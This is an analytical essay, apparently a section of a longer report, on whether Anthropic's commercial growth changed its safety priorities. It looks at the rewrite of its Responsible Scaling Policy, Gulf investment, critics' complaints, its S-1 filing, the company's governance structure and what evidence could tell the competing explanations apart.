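### Copying that nobody announces

A search of announcements will also miss some copying, because a rival can adopt a precaution without announcing it. A safety researcher who moves from Anthropic to Google takes her methods with her. A company may tighten a filter after reading one of Anthropic's risk reports and say nothing, either to avoid crediting a competitor or to keep criminals from learning how the filter works.

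Someone could misread the evaluator case in two ways. If they knew only that Anthropic announced its METR team in October and OpenAI announced its assessors in November, they would conclude that OpenAI had watched the arrangement work and copied it within a month. Reading only OpenAI's announcement, they would think the White House Accord explained everything and miss Altman's answer to Amodei.

Dubach proposes comparing how fast rivals adopt Anthropic's safety practices with how fast its capabilities spread, and in May 2026 he judged that capabilities were spreading faster. A fair comparison would count the days until a rival's version was about as good as the original, because signing an agreement is much quicker than building a product. If that difference is ignored, embedded evaluators look like a counterexample, because OpenAI had a version running, or at least agreed, about two months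 after Amodei proposed the idea, but took far longer to catch up in sales to businesses after Claude Code appeared in February 2025. By the fairer measure, Moonshot had nearly matched Claude on one coding test by October, and OpenAI had not yet matched Anthropic's terms for evaluators.

Regular testing would reveal much of what company announcements leave out. An independent group could send the same several hundred biology and hacking requests to every leading model each quarter and publish the refusal rates. If rivals' rates rose towards Anthropic's after its best quarters, and rose most at its most direct competitors, its commercial success would be a plausible cause even if no executive said so. The rates could also converge because Anthropic loosened its own filters to win back customers, which would mean its rivals were influencing it.

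## How to judge whether success changed the company's priorities

Critics say that Anthropic has already given way to its rivals on more important issues than biology filters, and that money changed the company. To test whether money changed it, one can list by date the decisions in which safety and revenue conflicted, and see whether Anthropic chose differently as it grew.

Decisions that involved no conflict between principle and profit don't belong on the list. Anthropic ruled out entertainment products early on because they might be addictive, according to *The dark horse of AI labs*, a column in *The Economist* from summer 2025. It sold tools for work instead, and businesses bought them eagerly, so the choice doesn't show what the founders would have done if ruling out entertainment had cost the company money.

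### Three explanations for the same conduct

If the list did show Anthropic dropping precautions as it grew, its leaders may have come to care less about safety. They may also care as much as ever but face stronger rivals, so that each precaution puts the company at a greater disadvantage. Or they may have planned all along to compete at the frontier, and outsiders misread the early caution.

In the formula used earlier for costly signals, managers take a precaution if b + v > c, where b is the precaution's private benefit, v is the value the managers put on safety and c is the profit they give up. Caring less about safety lowers v, while stronger competition and company growth both raise c. Anthropic was valued at about $4 billion when it promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. It was valued at $380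 billion when it withdrew the promise in February 2026. Suppose a pause costs 5% of the company's value and has no private benefit, and the managers would give up $1 billion for the added safety. They would pause at the 2023 valuation, when it costs $200 million, but not at the 2026 valuation, when it costs $19 billion, even though they value safety as much as before.

But the models of 2026 were far more dangerous than those of 2023, so a pause would prevent more harm and v should have grown too. If managers would still pay only $1 billion to avert a much larger danger, they in effect value safety less than they did in 2023.

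Some evidence from Amodei's time at OpenAI suggests that the strategy always required competing. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her history of OpenAI that he wanted the company to enlarge its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. Anthropic did much the same with Mythos in 2026. If that was always the plan, success didn't change it, though people may still think the plan was wrong.

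| Explanation | Precautions that lose ground to rivals | Precautions that cost only money | Laws that bind every company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed values | Anthropic drops them | It drops many of these too | It resists them or waters them down |
| Same values, stronger competition | It drops them as rivals catch up | It keeps them | It supports them |
| A strategy that always required competing | It never firmly intended to take them | It keeps them | It supports them |

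The last two columns matter most for the charge that a company's values changed, because the company can't blame competition for dropping a precaution that gives its rivals no advantage, or for weakening a law that would bind them too.

### The decisions in order

| Date | Decision | What Anthropic put first |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Holds back the first Claude | Safety |
| September 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards fall behind | Safety |
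| July 2025 | Decides to seek money from Gulf states | Capital |
| September 2025 | Tightens its ban on Chinese-controlled customers | Security, as Amodei sees it |
| 24 February 2026 | Withdraws the promise to pause alone | Its place in the race |
| 26 February 2026 | Refuses the Pentagon's terms | Its limits on use |
| February to June 2026 | Holds back the Mythos models | Safety |
| September 2026 | Replaces the rule on keeping Fable customers' data | Disputed |
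| October 2026 | Gives METR's staff access like its own risk teams' | Safety |

The list doesn't show a steady decline in caution. Within one month, Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise, risked a large part of its business over two limits on military use, and began holding back its most capable models.

Nine decisions are also too few to establish a trend. If a list had eight decisions, five of them cautious, the first four would all be cautious about 7% of the time by chance alone. Only one of the last four would then be cautious, and the company would seem to have become less cautious over time. People also choose which decisions go on such lists, as Amodei and Calvin both did.

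The kinds of decisions Anthropic made reveal more than their number. It kept accepting setbacks that it could roughly estimate and end when it liked, such as a four-month delay or the loss of one customer, but it gave up the promise that could have set it back without limit. If anything, the company became less willing to bind itself in advance as it grew.

### Gulf money

In July 2025 *WIRED* published a message in which Amodei told his staff why he had reluctantly decided to seek investment from Gulf states. *The dark horse of AI labs* reports that he told them a business would find it hard to live by the rule that "no bad person should ever profit from our success". He told *The Economist* that he still worried about the security of American companies' data centres in the region, but that his doubts about its money had eased: "Those are big sources of capital."

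This is the clearest case on the list of a principle giving way to a need for money, because Amodei said that was why he gave it up. It tells us less about his concern for safety. Making a profit doesn't give an investor control of a model, and two months later Anthropic tightened its ban on Chinese-controlled customers at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei seems to have decided that authoritarian governments could share in the returns but should not have the technology. A critic can fairly reply that big investors tend to gain influence, and that the next principle that makes it hard to run the business may matter more.

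### The promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

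Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic commits to the industry-wide measures only under certain conditions. Its promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

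- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it has done so.
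- If a competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when a company would lose the most by pausing. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases. It argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It concedes in the same passage that this situation "has not yet arisen".

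Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the old policy, he wrote, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher danger thresholds would do the public little good and could be "extremely damaging to the company", because it would trigger a pause. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments, but he expected more honest reports once bad news carried no automatic penalty.

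Anthropic therefore replies to the charge of backsliding that it gained regular reports on the risk from all its models, and outside reviews of them, in exchange. The August report partly supports this, since Anthropic raised its estimate of one risk three months before selling shares. But an admission is easier to make when it obliges nobody to do anything. The promise of review is also narrow. Unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for an outside review, Anthropic must get one only if it has removed important information from the public report and decides that a model is highly capable. It has, however, sought reviews without being obliged to.

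Karnofsky also denied that a unilateral pause was ever a main goal. He had worked with METR on the idea of such policies in 2023, and METR's first post about them suggested an escape clause for when rivals rushed ahead. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had made a binding promise. His account is consistent with a strategy that always required competing, but that doesn't help someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical review, objects that many people had relied on the promise when making important decisions.

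The dates also fit the competition explanation. *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*, a critical commentary, reports that in February 2025 Google DeepMind made any pause conditional on industry-wide adoption. Two months later, OpenAI allowed itself to lower its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

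That sequence helps Anthropic answer the charge that money changed it, but it counts against the demonstration claim. Rivals had published frameworks like Anthropic's and then weakened them. Anthropic weakened its own framework, its best-known precaution, about a year later, and its sales grew roughly tenfold over that year. Commercial success did not keep the rivals or Anthropic itself to the original standard.

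Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April it made the policy stricter by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it specified that AI would not count as having dramatically accelerated research if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that a steady trend is more likely to continue than to speed up. Critics would expect a company to move a threshold as its models approached it, and METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had a week after this revision were already past the threshold.

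### The pressure to survive

A week before the rewrite, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Amodei had said on a podcast, "The pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible." He added that Anthropic was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold a year.

A company that has just raised $30 billion can normally survive without growing tenfold, but it may need that growth if it has signed contracts for computing power that it couldn't otherwise pay for. Success can therefore make a company less free, even if nobody's values change and no rival gets stronger, because the company uses each good year to justify commitments it has to meet the next year.

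This explanation should be getting less convincing. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by the time of its S-1, according to Mowshowitz, nearly twice the commitments due by the end of September 2027. If it gives up further precautions in 2027 without a collapse in sales, it can't easily say it did so to survive.

### Calvin's nine items

Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, posted his list in October 2026, while Anthropic was facing criticism over a leaked draft of its AI bill (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). Amodei's answers come from the full reply and summary in Mowshowitz.

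| Calvin's item | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. A team to design its own chips | Ordinary business, from before his call to slow down |
| 2. Computing deals worth $500 billion | The same |
| 3. Claude leads 26% of AI development tasks | The same |
| 4. Heavy spending on speeding up AI research | The same |
| 5. The policy rewrite that dropped the promise to pause | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
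| 6. A weaker "frontier compliance framework", with nothing binding on models used inside the company | The same |
| 7. A letter to Congress that blamed Claude's break-ins on a misconfiguration | Anthropic could have handled it better |
| 8. The comment that "you can't do safety from second place" | The same |
| 9. A draft bill that would override much state law | The same |

Items 1 to 4 are weak evidence of change, because a company that always meant to compete at the frontier would do all of them, and so would one that had stopped caring about safety. Amodei's answer about timing is fair for contracts signed before September, but it will become less convincing with time. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in early November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Two months was too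 little time to redirect such a programme, but the same report a year from now would be much harder to excuse.

The comment about second place goes further than Amodei's own account of the strategy. In a footnote to his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, only less powerfully. One reason is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A firm in second place can do that too. If so, Anthropic could fall somewhat behind for the sake of safety and still have some influence on its rivals, and staying in front is a preference that it has to justify each time.

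The draft bill is the best evidence of the company's values, because a law would bind rivals too. Mowshowitz found it stronger in some ways than the bill it was based on and weaker in others. He did not think it clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would override. Calvin thought the draft would make it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous system. But Anthropic also supported a stronger version of California's SB 53, and in November Amodei proposed a law with compulsory audits and speed limits on AI research by AI. The record is mixed, and the draft is the more worrying part because the public saw it only through a leak.

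Amodei took responsibility for the mistakes, and a company of Anthropic's size can be expected to make some. If its mistakes were random, it should sometimes be too strict and sometimes too lax. All three of the errors he conceded served Anthropic's interests at the time. However, Calvin was unlikely to list cases of excessive caution, and Anthropic's biology filters may be one.

### What the company told investors

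Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic needs recursive self-improvement to keep up with its rivals and will slow down only if the whole industry does. Critics consider this hypocritical because Amodei warns about the same process. But a company with such a plan has to disclose it to people buying its shares, and hiding it would have been worse. Amodei argues that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable while authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, so the law should limit how fast everyone develops it. He said Anthropic had already taken first steps towards voluntarily following his proposed rules, and would stop building AI if it concluded that nobody could build it safely.

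Within about five weeks, Anthropic told investors that it needed recursive self-improvement to keep up, and its chief executive asked for a law to restrain it. A company trapped by competition would do both, but so might a cynical company that expected the law to fail. To tell them apart, one would have to compare how much lobbying money and political goodwill Anthropic devotes to such a law with how much it devotes to its other requests to Congress.

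The insistence on moving together has some theoretical support. In the race model described earlier, one company of three that slowed down alone reduced risk by about a quarter as much as a common rule would. That is a small benefit for a large sacrifice, but it is well above the near-zero benefit that Anthropic's leaders seem to expect from slowing down alone.

### The critics and the people who left

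On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic listed its shares, the Center for AI Safety published a protest called *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, using its safety brand to attract investors and staff, weakening its pledges and lobbying in its own interest. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

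The roughly 90 names on the site include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economics Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and a former prime minister of Nepal. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed up AI development, signed alongside the heads of groups that want to pause it. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre, as saying, "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything."

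The signatories' variety makes the statement harder to dismiss as one faction's grievance, but it also means they can't all have signed for the same reason. Someone who wants AI built faster is unlikely to mind that Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, but may strongly object to its lobbying. Several signatories run or invest in companies that could gain if Anthropic's influence shrank. Only the accusation about weakened pledges describes a change over time. The word "quietly" in that accusation is unfair to Anthropic, which announced the rewrite, published a log of the changes and had a senior executive explain it to a magazine.

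Nate Soares, who signed the statement and heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a test that doesn't depend on whether the company's priorities changed. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he asked whether the company acts sensibly given its leaders' beliefs. He wasn't sure whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone in order to build it more safely than others would. But he was confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By that standard, Anthropic's work for binding laws matters more than its filters.

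Soares also described an interview in which Amodei said that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, was not mainly worried about the company. Coxon rejected that account almost immediately. According to Nolan, on the day of the listing he joined more than 100 people outside the company's headquarters protesting for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

Steven Adler has said that many researchers he knows see Anthropic as the company most likely to get everyone killed. This is weak evidence that the company changed, because Adler worked at OpenAI and was relaying other people's opinions. The company with the most capable models could also be the most likely to cause a catastrophe even if it were as careful as ever, so those researchers may object to Anthropic's lead at least as much as to its conduct.

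Better evidence of change comes from the three former employees and two other people familiar with the company who told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that the company remains "true to our vision", which is hard to check. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 staff. If, to use invented numbers, the first 200 all joined for the sake of safety and a quarter of the next 4,800 did, the share would fall from 100% to 28% without anyone changing their mind. Anthropic could replace these numbers with real ones by publishing the results of anonymous staff surveys each year.

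Resignations alone are hard to interpret, because people who leave in alarm speak to reporters and satisfied employees rarely do. The share of safety researchers who leave each year would be more useful, especially compared with the same figure for OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### What the ownership structure protects

Even if Anthropic's values have not changed, public shareholders might now try to change them. The cover of the S-1 describes several barriers to this, and the table combines them with what Mowshowitz found later in the filing.

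| Part of the structure | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to balance profit, people affected and public benefit | Gives directors cover when they put safety ahead of returns | Make them put safety first |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | Vote on most other shareholder matters |
| Founders' single share, with 50.1% of the general vote | Outvotes all the public shareholders together | Choose the Trust's directors |
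| Founders and employees acting together | Can overrule the Trust | Remove the duty to balance interests merely by overruling it |
| Public shareholders | Can sell, which lowers the price | Outvote the founders |

An investor who thinks the biology filters are too strict therefore cannot loosen them by voting. Roberto Tallarita's warning about share prices still applies, because a falling price makes it more expensive to raise money and shrinks the pay of staff who hold stock. The founders are less exposed to a falling price than most. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026) that each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing the vote. It also reported that their control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

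All this allows the founders to be cautious but doesn't require them to be. The Trust is the only part meant to hold them to the mission. Its five trustees have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. Even in the original design, a large enough majority of stockholders could override the Trust, though the required majority would grow over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by people who helped design the Trust.

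The structure has had one public test on a major safety promise. According to Slashdot, the board, which the Trust helps to choose, unanimously approved withdrawing the promise to pause. Perhaps the directors agreed with Karnofsky that the promise did more harm than good. But nobody outside the company knows of a case in which the Trust stopped the founders from doing something they wanted to do, so its power over them is still theoretical.

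The founders' vote makes future evidence easier to interpret. If Anthropic's precautions weaken after the listing, the founders can't say that shareholders voted for the change.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

If Anthropic delayed alone, at a loss to itself, while a rival was ahead, that would be strong evidence that success had not changed its priorities. It has not done this since it became a leading company. It was ahead when it held Mythos back, and Amodei, as quoted by Constantin, wrote that doing so had probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months.

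A year without such a delay, however, is only weak evidence that a company's values have changed. Suppose a company with unchanged values would delay alone in 10% of the years it spent behind, and a company with changed values in 1%. Someone who began with even odds would be 91% confident of unchanged values after one such delay, but a year without one would lower their confidence only from 50% to 48%.

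In the opposite case, when Anthropic is clearly ahead, a failure to act cautiously would be better evidence that its priorities had changed. Anthropic has promised in writing to delay a highly capable model when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Suppose a company with unchanged values would keep that promise 80% of the time, and one with changed values 20%. If we started at 50%, one broken promise would lower the probability that Anthropic's values were unchanged to 20%, and competition would be a poor excuse. However, Anthropic judges for itself whether it has such a lead, and leads are short. By October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

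Before each major release, METR's staff inside the company could record whether they think Anthropic is clearly ahead and whether its model has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic's own answers were regularly more convenient for the company than METR's, outsiders could see that without guessing at anyone's motives.
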